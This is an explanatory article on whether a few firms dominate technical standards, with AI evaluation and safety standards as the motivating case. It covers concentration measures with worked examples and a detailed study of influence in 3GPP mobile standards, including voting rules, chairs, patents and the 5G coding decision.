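# Concentration of influence over technical standards for AI evaluation and safety

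## What technical standards are, who writes them and how concentration is measured

A technical standard is an agreed, written specification, test method or requirement meant for repeated use. Standards set the shape of a charging plug, the strength of a shipping container and the signals between a phone and a mast. Companies employ many of the experts who write standards, and in some fields, especially mobile telecommunications, a few companies supply most of the text. Governments, standards bodies and AI developers are now writing standards for testing AI systems and limiting the harm they do, which raises the question of whether a few firms will gain the same influence over them.

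The formal definition is narrower. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" for common and repeated use. The wording comes from a guide (ISO/IEC, 2004) that the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reconfirmed in February 2026. European Union law adds that compliance is not compulsory. Both definitions exclude specifications that everybody uses but no recognised body has approved. Some of the most important tests in AI are of this kind, so the broader meaning is more useful.

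*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) points out that in legal usage a "standard" is an open-ended test such as reasonableness, in contrast to a precise "rule". A technical standard is closer to the lawyer's rule. It also differs from the many published lists of AI principles, because a standard would have to turn a principle such as "be fair" into something an outsider can check.

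### Four kinds of standard

A compatibility specification, such as USB-C, lets products from different makers work together. The formal term is *interface standard*, which Electropedia (2013) defines as covering requirements on products "at their points of interconnection". In AI, the industry consortium C2PA writes specifications for records that certify where a picture or video came from. These records are of little use unless one company's software can read those written by another's.

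A test method specifies how to measure something, but it doesn't have to define what result is good enough. The engineering association IEEE has one for the robustness of AI image-recognition services and another for the security of operating systems in connected vehicles. The second also contains requirements, as standards documents often mix types.

Management-process standards set requirements for how an organisation works, including who is responsible, what it must document and how it reviews risks. They don't set requirements for the product itself, so a company can comply fully and still ship a bad product. ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard of this kind for information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is one for AI.

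A safety requirement sets a limit meant to reduce harm, including harm to people who neither make nor buy the product. Rules for how a child's car seat must hold up in a crash are a familiar example. Few such requirements have been finished for AI. The closest equivalents are probably the standards that European committees are drafting to support the EU's AI Act.

### How a standard arises, and how it gains force

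Recognised standards bodies write formal standards. The members of ISO and IEC are countries, each with a national standards body or committee. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), these national members send experts to the technical committees, subcommittees and working groups that draft the standards. One country runs the secretariat of each committee, and a convenor leads each working group. In Europe, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), CEN and CENELEC, the general and electrotechnical bodies, work through national representation, while ETSI, the telecommunications body, works through direct participation. A firm can therefore take part in ETSI in its own name but has to go through a national delegation at CEN.

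Companies can also set up their own consortium. In the mid-1990s, Tim Berners-Lee and several browser developers grew tired of slow debates at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the main body for internet protocols, and left to found the World Wide Web Consortium. Mueller and Yoo consider this healthy competition between standards bodies. Such competition also means that a firm that dislikes one body's rules may be able to take its work elsewhere.

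The remaining route is adoption through use. Nvidia's CUDA, a platform for running computations on the company's chips, became the norm for training AI models without any committee adopting it. This de facto standard can also weaken without a formal decision. Mueller and Yoo note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek bypassed CUDA for some functions.

However a standard is developed, compliance starts out voluntary. The law can give firms a reason to follow a standard without making it compulsory. When the European Commission requests a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a firm that follows this "harmonised standard" is presumed to comply with the law. A firm may comply in another way, but then it has to show that it does.

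*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) includes government procurement requirements in what it calls the "power of the purse". The EU regulation has an article on the use of technical specifications in public procurement. According to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal AI testing centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support evaluation when agencies buy AI.

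Insurers can refuse cover, or charge more for it, when a firm ignores a standard. Standards can also matter after the fact, in litigation. The AI law that Colorado adopted in 2024 required developers and deployers to use "reasonable care" to avoid discrimination. When a law requires care without listing the steps, a published standard is an obvious place for a court to look. If the court relies on it, the people who wrote that voluntary standard have in effect written part of a legal duty.

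### What an AI evaluation consists of

An AI evaluation starts with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tester runs the model on the benchmark through a harness (the software, tools and settings around the model) and gets a score. To assess safety, someone then compares the score with a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed.

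FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent example, DualChem, which Scale AI, a private company, built with the US government's testing centre and released in October 2026. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 models on it and reported accuracy of around 50% in general and 67% for the best models. The models also answered most of the questions they had flagged as possibly dual-use. Scale sensibly keeps the questions private so that models don't see them in training, but this also makes the test harder for outsiders to check.

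Each part involves choices that affect the result. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that changing the wording of prompts can significantly shift benchmark performance. NIST devotes a document to arguing that evaluators should use an explicit statistical model to analyse their results.

Thresholds involve even more judgement. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes developers naming a level of capability in advance and committing to add safeguards once a model reaches it or, if those look insufficient, to halt further scaling and deployment. The paper also collects complaints about loose wording. OpenAI's 2023 policy referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a given model provides that.

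A score of 67% on DualChem does not show that a model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous, because answering biology questions is very different from helping a novice make a weapon. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

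OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared standards based on capability thresholds. It names perplexity, roughly a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the most promising basis alongside other evaluations. If OpenAI's competitors accept this, one company will have chosen the measure for all of them before any committee meets.

### The bodies at work on AI

Faveri and colleagues point to a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, but a handful of bodies matter most for evaluation and safety. SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC's joint committee for information technology (JTC 1), has issued dozens of AI standards since 2017, mostly on management and terminology. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the harmonised standards for the AI Act. The US centre, part of NIST in the Commerce Department,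 began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that its director was leaving after three months. The centre took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the order covered in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre tests commercial models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, helps industry develop voluntary standards, and works to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". The centre also drafts methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) calls for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the help that a model gives people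 beyond what they already know. The UK AI Security Institute is also a government testing body. MLCommons is a consortium that builds benchmarks, and the Frontier Model Forum is a small alliance of leading AI developers that works on best practices. A Standards Authority for Frontier AI has also been proposed.

These bodies can build on one another's work. For example, Pistillo suggests that developers first reach a preliminary consensus through the Frontier Model Forum on which capabilities to measure, and that bodies such as SC 42, JTC 21 or NIST then continue the work. This would probably be quick, but it would also let the developers write the first draft.

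### Being present, supplying the text and deciding

"Influence" can mean at least three things: being represented on a committee, writing the text that others discuss, and deciding what the final document contains. Counting members, as one can for JTC 21, measures only representation. Counting contributions (the technical documents that members submit for discussion or approval), as researchers do for the mobile standards body 3GPP, measures how much text members supply.

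Evidence on China shows that a country can participate much more in standards bodies without gaining much influence. The United States Studies Centre found that the number of ISO committees in which China participates fully rose from 465 to 763 over about two decades. But outsiders do not know how many people each country sends, and a small, driven team can achieve more than a large, disorganised one. The Centre thinks that measuring influence directly would require data on voting patterns or submission rates, which are not public. It cites a study for the US government which concluded that Chinese state-backed delegates had participated more and made more submissions at ISO and IEC, but that their effective influence had increased only minimally.

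Chinese companies' share of annual contributions to the telecommunications arm of the International Telecommunication Union rose from 4% in 2002 to 55% in 2021, and other participants complained of dozens of "low-quality proposals". The US study found Chinese influence more pronounced there than in other bodies, so submitting more contributions may bring some influence, though the Centre attributes much of the difference to the body's unusual structure.

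Under ISO/IEC (1994), drafts from JTC 1 needed approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that voted. If 40 vote, 30 must approve, so 11 can block a text, even one they did not help write. Companies have no vote of their own under such a rule, but they can appear in several delegations at once. The Centre gives the example of an American company that pays for its experts in London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Sydney to take part on behalf of the countries where they work. Much is also decided before any vote, when a rapporteur, who manages and edits one item of work, settles which wording goes into the draft.

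### Three measures of concentration

Economists have standard ways to describe how unequally a few firms divide a market, and the same formulas work for contributions, committee chairs or votes. Let $s_i$ be the share of firm $i$ among $n$ firms. The k-firm concentration ratio adds up the $k$ largest shares:

$$CR_k = s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_k \quad \text{(largest first)}$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) squares every share before adding, so that large firms weigh more:

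$$HHI = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2$$

With shares in per cent, it runs from near 0 (very many small firms) to 10,000 (a single firm). The Gini coefficient measures inequality among the firms in the count. With each firm's number of contributions $x_i$ in order from smallest to largest,

$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,x_i}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

It is 0 when all firms contribute equally and approaches 1 when one firm in a large group contributes everything.

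Take an invented committee of ten firms that submit 100 contributions in a year, of which the committee adopts 25:

| Firm | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Adopted | 6 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For submissions, the three-firm ratio is 30 + 20 + 15 = 65%. The HHI is 900 + 400 + 225 + 100 + 64 + 36 + 25 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 1,764. Ten equal firms would give 1,000, and this committee is about as concentrated as one with 5.7 equal firms (10,000/1,764). The weighted sum $\sum i\,x_i$ for the Gini coefficient is 782, so $G$ = 1,564/1,000 − 1.1 = 0.464.

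The three measures can move differently. If ten more firms join and submit nothing, the concentration ratio and the HHI stay the same, but the Gini coefficient rises to 0.732. If instead only three firms remain, with equal shares, the Gini coefficient falls to 0, which indicates perfect equality, while the HHI rises to 3,333. A Gini coefficient therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the count includes members that submit nothing.

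All three measures depend on what one counts. Firm A leads in submissions, where D has 10%, but D leads in adopted text with 8 of 25 documents, or 32%. The HHI for adopted text is 2,096. This count treats all adopted documents as equal, although one might define the pass mark of a safety test and another might correct a typing error. Ownership and funding can also hide concentration. If A pays for D's delegates, their shares should be combined, which raises the HHI for submissions by 2 × 30 × 10 = 600, to 2,364, even though the list of names stays the same.

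Some influence does not appear in such a table. A firm may persuade the committee never to open a topic, or a chair may decide which proposals get time. A standard that arises through use may have no committee. CUDA, for example, became the norm without anyone submitting rival contributions. Measuring concentration among AI benchmarks would require other counts, such as who paid for each test and who wrote its tasks.

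## How a few firms shape mobile telecommunications standards

The Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the specifications that let phones from different makers work on different mobile networks. It publishes its rules, meeting reports and company proposals, so outsiders can count each company's proposals and see what became of them. Standards organisations from Japan, China, Europe, the US, South Korea and India run 3GPP jointly, and companies take part by joining one of them. Company engineers do most of the technical work in working groups, and larger plenary groups approve the results.

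### From a proposal to a frozen release

A big change usually starts as a study item, in which engineers compare possible solutions and write a technical report. A work item then produces or amends a specification. Under the working procedures of 3GPP (2025), a new work item needs a rapporteur and at least four supporting members, who go on record and should help with the work. A start-up has to persuade three other members that its idea deserves their engineers' time. A multinational may be able to meet the requirement alone, at least on paper, because one corporate group can hold several memberships and each counts separately.

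In practice most items have much more support than this. Baron, Gupta and Roberts (2015), in *Unpacking 3GPP standards*, built a database from 3GPP's files and found an average of 9.6 supporting companies per work item. They counted 335 companies that had supported at least one item, but ten of these made up 58% of all supporter listings. The most active company supported 1,815 items. Two of the three authors worked at Qualcomm, a chip maker that also earns a lot from patents on mobile standards, so their interpretations need more caution than their counts, which come from public records.

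Once work begins, members submit contributions, and the chair of the working group decides which of them the meeting will discuss. Baron and colleagues gathered 301,316 contributions from 2005 to 2013. Only 7% were rejected or withdrawn, but working groups never got to another 15%, usually because time ran out. They approved 27%, asked for revisions to 24% and merely "noted" 21%. The outcome of the rest is missing. A small firm with one important proposal can therefore lose without anybody arguing against it, while a large firm can offer several solutions to the same problem and resubmit any that weren't discussed at the next meeting.

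Attendance is expensive. Each working group met six to eight times a year, in cities on different continents. Baron and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 3.45 million hours in 3GPP meetings between 2005 and 2014, or roughly 1,700 years of work at 2,000 hours a year, excluding travel and research. A small firm can perhaps follow one group properly, while Huawei or Ericsson can keep specialists in every group who notice when a decision in one helps or hurts a proposal in another.

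The rules also tie formal rights to attendance. A member that misses three consecutive face-to-face meetings of a group loses its place on that group's voting list. People who join a face-to-face meeting remotely cannot vote or raise an objection. 3GPP urges a member that cannot send anyone to find other members to present its views, which is easier for a company that others want to do business with.

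Much of the negotiation happens outside the meeting room. If a delegate objects to a contribution, its author has to work out a new version with the objector, which can take several rounds. Companies can also settle on a position before the meeting, for example in an industry consortium with fewer members than 3GPP. According to Baron and colleagues, Aija Leiponen's 2008 study used data on 3GPP work items and related consortia to analyse how alliances affect the chance that 3GPP accepts a firm's change requests. She found that firms with ties to peers in consortia tended to have more influence on the specifications. The ties may not have caused this influence, since a firm with excellent engineers would be welcome in a consortium and would probably do well at 3GPP anyway. If they did, 3GPP's open membership helps a small firm less than it seems to, because its rivals may already have agreed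 on a position in a consortium.

Working groups try to decide by consensus, which 3GPP defines as general agreement in which no "important part of the concerned interest" sustains its opposition on a substantive issue. A single objector therefore has no guaranteed veto, and somebody has to judge which opponents are important. If consensus fails, the chair can call a vote. 3GPP's current rules (2026) require 71% of the votes cast, excluding abstentions, for a proposal to pass.

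Each voting member has one vote, but a corporate group with many memberships can cast up to 16, with no more than 8 through any one regional organisation. If a group casts 16 votes against a proposal and everyone else votes in favour, the proposal fails when 55 votes are cast (39/55 = 70.9% support) but passes when 56 are cast (40/56 = 71.4%). A group can therefore block a proposal alone when few members vote, but it needs allies in a larger ballot. A member can also carry proxies for up to five others at a face-to-face meeting, which makes it easier to collect allies' votes. According to 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes*, the voting software has applied the 16-vote cap since February 2024.

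The chair can also declare a "working agreement", a tentative decision for cases in which a clear majority faces a small but stubborn minority. The agreement stands unless opponents demand a vote at least a week before the relevant meeting, in which case it needs 71% support to survive. Work continues on the basis of the agreement in the meantime, so the minority has to organise against a decision that other engineers are already building on.

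When a specification is about 80% complete, the plenary group can approve it. From then on, members can alter it only through change requests, which set out the exact new wording. The plenary freezes a release (a dated package of specifications) when its functions are stable and about 99% of the work is complete. New features and functional changes are then normally not allowed. *The IETF, and reading the record*, an online guide to standards procedures, notes that a plenary can still make an exception by consensus.

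Once a release is frozen, a company whose invention is ready a few months late may have to wait for the next one, but the frozen release still needs corrections. Baron and colleagues counted 152,854 change requests from 1994 to 2012, of which 58% were essential corrections and 16% added a feature. Plenary groups rejected only about 2%, so most of the filtering happens earlier, in the working groups. A company that can pay people to maintain a specification for years gets a say in how its ambiguities are resolved.

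### What a chair can do

Besides setting the agenda, the chair judges whether the group has reached consensus and words the question if there is a vote. When the choice is between options A and B, the rules require the chair to hold a separate yes-or-no vote on each and to choose which comes first. The order can decide the outcome. For example, if 25% of members accept only A, 25% accept only B and the other half accept either, whichever option comes first gets 75% and wins.

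Members elect chairs and vice-chairs to two-year terms by secret ballot. The rules require impartiality, and a member can take a complaint about a biased chair to 3GPP's top coordination group. But a candidate needs a letter of support from the member they represent, and the job takes so much time that a company with three standards engineers can hardly spare one to serve all members. MacTech reports that Strategy Analytics, a market-research firm, ranked Ericsson first for such posts during the 5G work.

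3GPP spreads its leadership posts among companies from different regions. In June 2026, according to *What a plenary is*, a chapter of an online guide, the plenary group for services and system architecture had a chair from Intel and vice-chairs from China Mobile, LG Electronics and Deutsche Telekom. The rules encourage this mix by saying that a group's leaders should not come from the same region or the same corporate group if other candidates are available. The rules do not prevent large companies from holding all four posts, as they did here.

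### What the counts show

In 2020, Strategy Analytics examined 13 leading companies in 3GPP, which had more than 600 members. The 13 had supplied more than 78% of 5G papers and led 77% of the 5G work items and study items in Releases 15 and 16, the first two releases with 5G. Release 16 was still in progress at the time. Strategy Analytics ranked Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia, Qualcomm and China Mobile highest overall, on criteria that included papers, leadership posts and rapporteurs.

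ABI Research, another market-research firm, published a breakdown by company in 2023, in RCR Wireless' *Huawei, Ericsson, and Nokia are the most active companies contributing to 5G*. Its table covers only the seven working groups that matter most for handsets, which receive about 80% of contributions. One column counts all written contributions and another counts those that 3GPP approved. Dividing the second figure by the first gives these approval rates:

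| Company | Submitted | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 43,753 | 15,266 | 35% |
| Ericsson | 36,375 | 11,601 | 32% |
| Nokia | 23,112 | 7,553 | 33% |
| Qualcomm | 18,471 | 5,523 | 30% |
| Samsung | 16,464 | 3,548 | 22% |
| ZTE | 15,291 | 3,415 | 22% |
| Intel | 10,770 | 2,151 | 20% |
| Other 13 companies in the top 20 | 75,509 | 15,796 | 21% |
| All companies outside the top 20 | 39,149 | 12,906 | 33% |
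| Total | 278,894 | 77,759 | 28% |

The three leading companies submitted 37% of the documents and accounted for 44% of those approved. Companies outside the top 20 had as high an approval rate as the leaders, while mid-ranked companies had a lower one. This is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that large firms get their documents approved and small firms don't.

Small companies' approval rates do not prove that the process is fair, because these companies may submit only what they expect to pass, or put their names to a larger company's proposal. Rates also depend on the type of document. Rohde & Schwarz, which makes testing equipment, had 80% of its 2,192 contributions approved, probably because many of them were uncontroversial corrections. Revisions distort the rates further. If a working group sends a proposal back twice and approves the third version, the files may show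 three contributions and one approval, a rate of 33% even though the proposal was accepted.

ABI's table gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 680 for submissions, equivalent to roughly 15 firms with equal shares. For approved documents the index is at least 840, equivalent to about 12 such firms. The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated only above 1,800, so no single company dominates 5G standards the way Nvidia's CUDA, for example, dominates AI computing. But RCR Wireless reports more than 400 participating companies, and most of them have very small shares.

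The academic count shows an even longer tail of firms that contributed little or nothing. In the database of Baron and colleagues, nine of the 492 firms that attended a meeting submitted 60% of all contributions, and 161 submitted none. In individual working groups, the ten most active firms supplied between 47% and 79% of contributions. These data end before 5G, but the leaders have hardly changed. ABI Research's *The Foremost Mobile Network Equipment Vendors are Leading the 3GPP Standardization Process* named six companies for 2009 to 2012: Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia Siemens Networks, Alcatel-Lucent, Qualcomm and Samsung. Nokia later bought Siemens's stake in their joint venture and took over Alcatel-Lucent, and the remaining five companies are the five largest contributors in ABI's 5G table.

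ABI Research's *Top Three 5G 3GPP Contributors* (2024) has newer totals, for 2016 to June 2024. Huawei submitted 95,411 contributions, Ericsson 78,046 and Nokia 54,892. The success rate was 39% for Huawei and 37% for each of the other two. These totals are more than twice those in the earlier table. Adding the missing working groups would explain only part of the difference, so ABI probably also changed what it counts, and the two sets are not reliable evidence of a trend.

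### How patents reward contributors

3GPP doesn't pay for contributions, but a successful one can make a patent very valuable. A company develops a method, applies for a patent and proposes the method to a working group. If the final specification requires it, the patent becomes a standard-essential patent, and every company that makes a compliant phone or base station needs a licence. The method competes with other solutions until the decision, but once manufacturers have designed products around the specification, they can no longer switch. The patent owner may then demand an excessive price, a risk economists call "hold-up".

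3GPP asks members to declare patents that may be essential as early as possible. The regional organisations should encourage licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and each binds its members to its own patent policy. 3GPP doesn't set a price, so the parties have to negotiate what counts as "fair", and quite often the courts have to settle it.

Researchers still disagree about how serious the hold-up problem is. The law professor Mark Lemley reported that more than 6,000 patents had been declared essential for 3G in Europe and that royalty demands added up to 130% of the price of a phone. Gupta (2013), one of the Qualcomm economists behind the database, argues in a preliminary paper, *The process and data behind standard setting in wireless communications*, that this is inconsistent with the success of 3G phones. The argument is fair for actual payments, since no company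 could stay in business while paying more in royalties than its phones sell for. However, companies often swap licences or negotiate lower rates, and those with no patents to swap are in a much weaker position, so some could be overcharged even in a successful industry.

Gupta also objects to dividing royalties by patent count, which would give the owner of 100 out of 1,000 essential patents 10% of the money. Some patents cover the core of the radio system and others a minor detail. This is a good objection, and it applies equally to counting contributions.

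The rewards also affect what companies propose. Rudi Bekkers and Byeongwoo Kang matched people at 3GPP meetings with the inventors named on essential patents. They found that many firms apply for patents of low technical merit just before a meeting, then send the inventors to negotiate the technology into the standard. A large company with patent lawyers and regular delegates is well placed to do this. Everyone who implements the standard may then have to pay for another licence without getting a better specification.

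### The choice of codes for 5G

Radio signals pick up noise, so transmitters add extra bits that let the receiver correct errors. The method for choosing these bits is called a channel code. 4G used turbo codes for data. For 5G, some companies wanted to keep improving turbo codes, while others proposed either low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which Robert Gallager invented in the early 1960s, or polar codes, which Erdal Arıkan published in 2009. Qualcomm and Samsung were among the main supporters of LDPC, and Huawei had invested heavily in polar codes.

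The working group for the radio signal decided in two steps, well before anyone sold a 5G phone. In Lisbon in October 2016, it chose LDPC over turbo codes for long blocks of user data. In Reno that November, it extended LDPC to shorter data blocks and chose polar codes, again over turbo codes, for the control channel, which carries the brief messages that phones and networks use to coordinate.

There are good technical reasons for this split, since LDPC decoders cope well with very high data rates and polar codes perform well on short messages. But the result also looks like a deal. Under the 71% rule, a coalition with 30% of the votes can block any option, so it can hold out for a share of the standard even if it has no hope of getting everything it wants. Both camps ended up with patents that other manufacturers need, and 5G phones have to support both codes.

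Engineering and bargaining probably both shaped the decision, though the result alone is not enough to tell how much each mattered. Huawei would have found it hard to win over so many other companies if polar codes had been useless for short messages. But if a small firm had been their only supporter, the group might well have chosen the simpler option of using one family of codes for everything.

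Arıkan was a professor at a Turkish university. His idea entered the standard after a company with thousands of engineers adopted it, ran the simulations and argued for it over many meetings. Good ideas from outsiders can get into 3GPP standards, but they seem to need a large sponsor.

### The TruePosition case

A company that fails to find enough support can appeal within 3GPP or go to court. TruePosition, an American firm, made technology for locating mobile phones, for example during emergency calls. Its method compared the times at which a phone's signal reached several receivers in the network. In 2011 it sued Ericsson, Qualcomm, Alcatel-Lucent and 3GPP under US antitrust law. It alleged that the three companies had conspired to use their leadership posts at 3GPP to keep its method out of a 4G release, while a competing method went in.

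In 2012 a federal court in Pennsylvania refused to dismiss the case, finding that the allegations, if true, could amount to an illegal conspiracy. Settlements then ended the dispute, so no court decided whether TruePosition's allegations were true. 3GPP added the same type of location method to 4G in a later release, but such a delay can be very costly for a firm that depends on one technology, because network operators buy equipment in the meantime.

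In July 2014, 3GPP added antitrust requirements to several articles of its rules. Its change history gives no reason, but the timing suggests that the change was related to the lawsuit. Chairs now remind each meeting that members have to obey competition law, and 3GPP offers its leaders training on the subject. A member that considers a chair biased can have its objection recorded in the minutes. The amendment also covered an article that requires members to exhaust 3GPP's internal appeals before suing. The rules call for these appeals to be quick, but they may still take too long for a small company that needs a decision before a release closes.

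### The worry about Chinese companies

Some American politicians fear that Chinese companies will steer mobile standards in the interest of the Chinese government. Eight Chinese organisations appear in ABI's top 20: Huawei, ZTE, CATT, vivo, OPPO, China Mobile, Lenovo and Xiaomi. Together they accounted for 35% of the submissions and 33% of the approved documents. If they had a similar share of votes, they could block a decision by acting together.

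Their overall approval rate, however, was 27%, slightly below the average, and it drops to 20% without Huawei. If 3GPP favoured Chinese proposals as such, the other seven should have done better. Huawei's record looks much more like those of Ericsson and Nokia, which sell the same kind of network equipment.

The 5G coding decision is mixed evidence on whether Chinese companies act as a bloc. In October 2016, Lenovo preferred LDPC for the long data blocks, against Huawei's proposal. Chinese internet users attacked Lenovo for this in 2018, and its leaders publicly insisted that the company had supported Huawei in the November 2016 round. Lenovo was able to oppose Huawei, but the backlash in China may have discouraged other Chinese companies from doing the same.

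The US government study discussed earlier found that effective Chinese influence at ISO and IEC had grown very little, although it did not find the same everywhere. American businesses also complain about things other than Chinese control. Fierce Network's *Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia lead in 5G contributions* notes that Qualcomm, the largest US contributor in ABI's table, has called "gaming" of the 3GPP process counterproductive, complaining that companies inflate their contribution counts to look like leaders. If so, inflated counts account for part of the apparent dominance of any prolific contributor, Chinese or not.

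3GPP has nonetheless tightened its rules. Besides the voting cap, it introduced limits in February 2025 on how many leaders of a working group may come from companies with the same home standards organisation. The limit is two at a time, and after four years with two, it drops to one for the next four years. Exceptions apply if nobody else stands. The rule restricts Chinese companies, but also Ericsson and Nokia, which both belong to the European organisation.

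### How well the defence of the system holds up

People who defend 3GPP argue, with some justification, that having a handful of large contributors is acceptable because they compete with each other. Baron and colleagues recount the "3G standards war" of the late 1990s, when Ericsson and Qualcomm fought publicly over the successor to 2G. The two companies resolved the dispute around 1998, but rival versions of 3G continued in two separate bodies. No company has since come close to controlling 3GPP. Even Huawei had only 20% of the approved documents in ABI's table, and its competitors have strong reasons to read its proposals carefully.

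Competition protects outsiders only where the large companies disagree. Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei all sell network equipment and own many essential patents. They may fight over whose method goes into the standard but have little reason to object to a complicated standard with room for everybody's patents.

Having buyers take part should help with this, because mobile operators buy the networks and want equipment from different makers to work together at a reasonable price. In ABI's table, the Japanese operator NTT DOCOMO and China Mobile had approval rates of 28% and 29%, close to Qualcomm's. Handset makers, which have to buy licences and often chips, did much worse. The six in the top 20 (LG Electronics, vivo, OPPO, Apple, Lenovo and Xiaomi) had only 15% of their contributions approved. Some of them were newcomers, which might explain much of the gap, but taking part evidently did not give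 them the same success as the network vendors. The people who ultimately pay for phones take no direct part.

Another defence is based on results. Marc Rysman and Timothy Simcoe (2008) compared patents disclosed to standards bodies with similar patents that were not, counting citations from later patents as a rough sign of technical importance. The disclosed patents already attracted more citations before disclosure, which suggests that the bodies pick important technology. They gained further citations afterwards, so becoming part of a standard also makes a technology more important. Gupta presents this as evidence about 3GPP, but the patents were disclosed to four other organisations, including IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force.

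Even if the finding carries over, it only compares technologies that got into a standard with patents in general. A working group could choose an above-average invention from a large company and overlook a better one from a firm that could not afford to attend the meetings. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to examine the unsuccessful proposals, including the 15% that nobody had time to discuss.

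## Why firms take part, and why safety standards give them different incentives

Standards work is expensive, and companies that don't take part can still use the finished document. A company therefore has to expect some private gain before it sends engineers to years of meetings. With a compatibility standard, the gain usually comes from getting everyone to use the same specification, preferably the company's own. With a safety standard, a company may gain more from a test that is easy to pass, or from one that its rivals fail.

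### Who finds it worth attending

Let $V$ be the total value that depends on a committee's decision, $s_i$ the share of it at stake for party $i$, and $c$ the fixed cost of taking part. Attending doesn't guarantee success, so let $p$ be the amount by which it raises the chance of getting one's way. The party sends experts if

$$p\,s_i V > c$$

Take an invented standard with 66 million dollars at stake. Sending experts costs 500,000 dollars and raises anyone's chance of success by 10 percentage points. The stakes, in dollars, are:

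| Party | Stake each | Stake of the whole group | Expected gain each from attending |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large firm | 10 million | 10 million | 1 million |
| 20 small firms | 300,000 | 6 million | 30,000 |
| 50 million members of the public | 1 | 50 million | 0.10 |

Only the large firm attends. The public has 76% of the total stake and nobody in the room.

The small firms could share the cost through an association. Each would pay 25,000 dollars for an expected gain of 30,000, but each would do better if the other 19 paid instead. The association could lose three members, since the remaining 17 would pay about 29,400 dollars each. If a fourth firm leaves, the cost per member rises to 31,250 dollars, which is more than the expected gain, so the remaining firms should give up too. Members of the public would need to pay only one cent each for an expected gain of ten cents. But collecting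 a cent from somebody costs more than a cent, and no single person's cent makes any difference.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake, even if the large group would gain more in total. He added that a large member often provides something that smaller members then enjoy without contributing. Small firms may be quite happy to leave standards work to a large firm when they want roughly the same standard, but their absence matters when they want a different one.

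The example probably understates small firms' disadvantage, because it assumes that the same money buys every firm the same influence, which isn't the case at 3GPP.

### Free-riding among contributors

Companies that do attend can still leave most of the work to others. Rosa (2023), in *Cooperation and Competition*, modelled this using data on 3G and 4G. In her model, a firm first decides which standardisation groups to join and then how many proposals to submit to each. She estimates that 10% more contributions shorten a standard's development time by about 2%. Everyone who sells compliant products benefits from the earlier finish, including competitors who contributed nothing, but each contributor bears the whole cost of its own work.

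In Rosa's data, 265 of the about 280 firms that contributed to 3GPP together supplied less than 15% of the contributions. These firms may be free-riding, or they may have little to offer.

Patent royalties give contributors a private reward. To find out how much it matters, Rosa simulated a rule that forced firms to license their essential patents for free. In the simulation, average participation fell by 7% and the average number of contributions by 18%. The first 4G release, which took almost three years, would have taken nearly a year longer. Firms that earn all their revenue from licensing would have almost disappeared from the process. But phones would have been 11 to 20 dollars cheaper, a saving of 3% to 5% of the average price in 2012.

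These figures depend on many assumptions. Rosa counts all contributions as equally valuable and measures success by speed, because quality is hard to observe. Some of the lost contributions might have been unnecessary. She also cites a 2021 study of two other standards bodies, by Timothy Simcoe and Qing Zhang, which found little evidence that changes in licensing rules drove patent owners away. The exact delay is therefore doubtful, but it seems plausible that some firms would do less work without royalties.

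A company that writes a good test for dangerous AI capabilities usually can't collect royalties from everyone who runs it. It may still write one to improve its reputation or to learn about the test early. But if these rewards are small, the companies most willing to pay for the work will tend to be those with a strong interest in what the test measures and how hard it is to pass.

### Agreeing on a method and agreeing on a safety test

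Suppose firms A and B have to choose between two radio methods, X and Y. A owns patents on X and B owns patents on Y. Each cell gives A's profit and then B's, in millions of dollars:

| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses X | 10, 6 | 0, 0 |
| A uses Y | 0, 0 | 6, 10 |

If the firms agree on method X, B will still wish they had chosen Y. But if B switches alone, its profit drops from 6 million to nothing, so nobody has to police the agreement. The firms' only conflict is over which method to choose.

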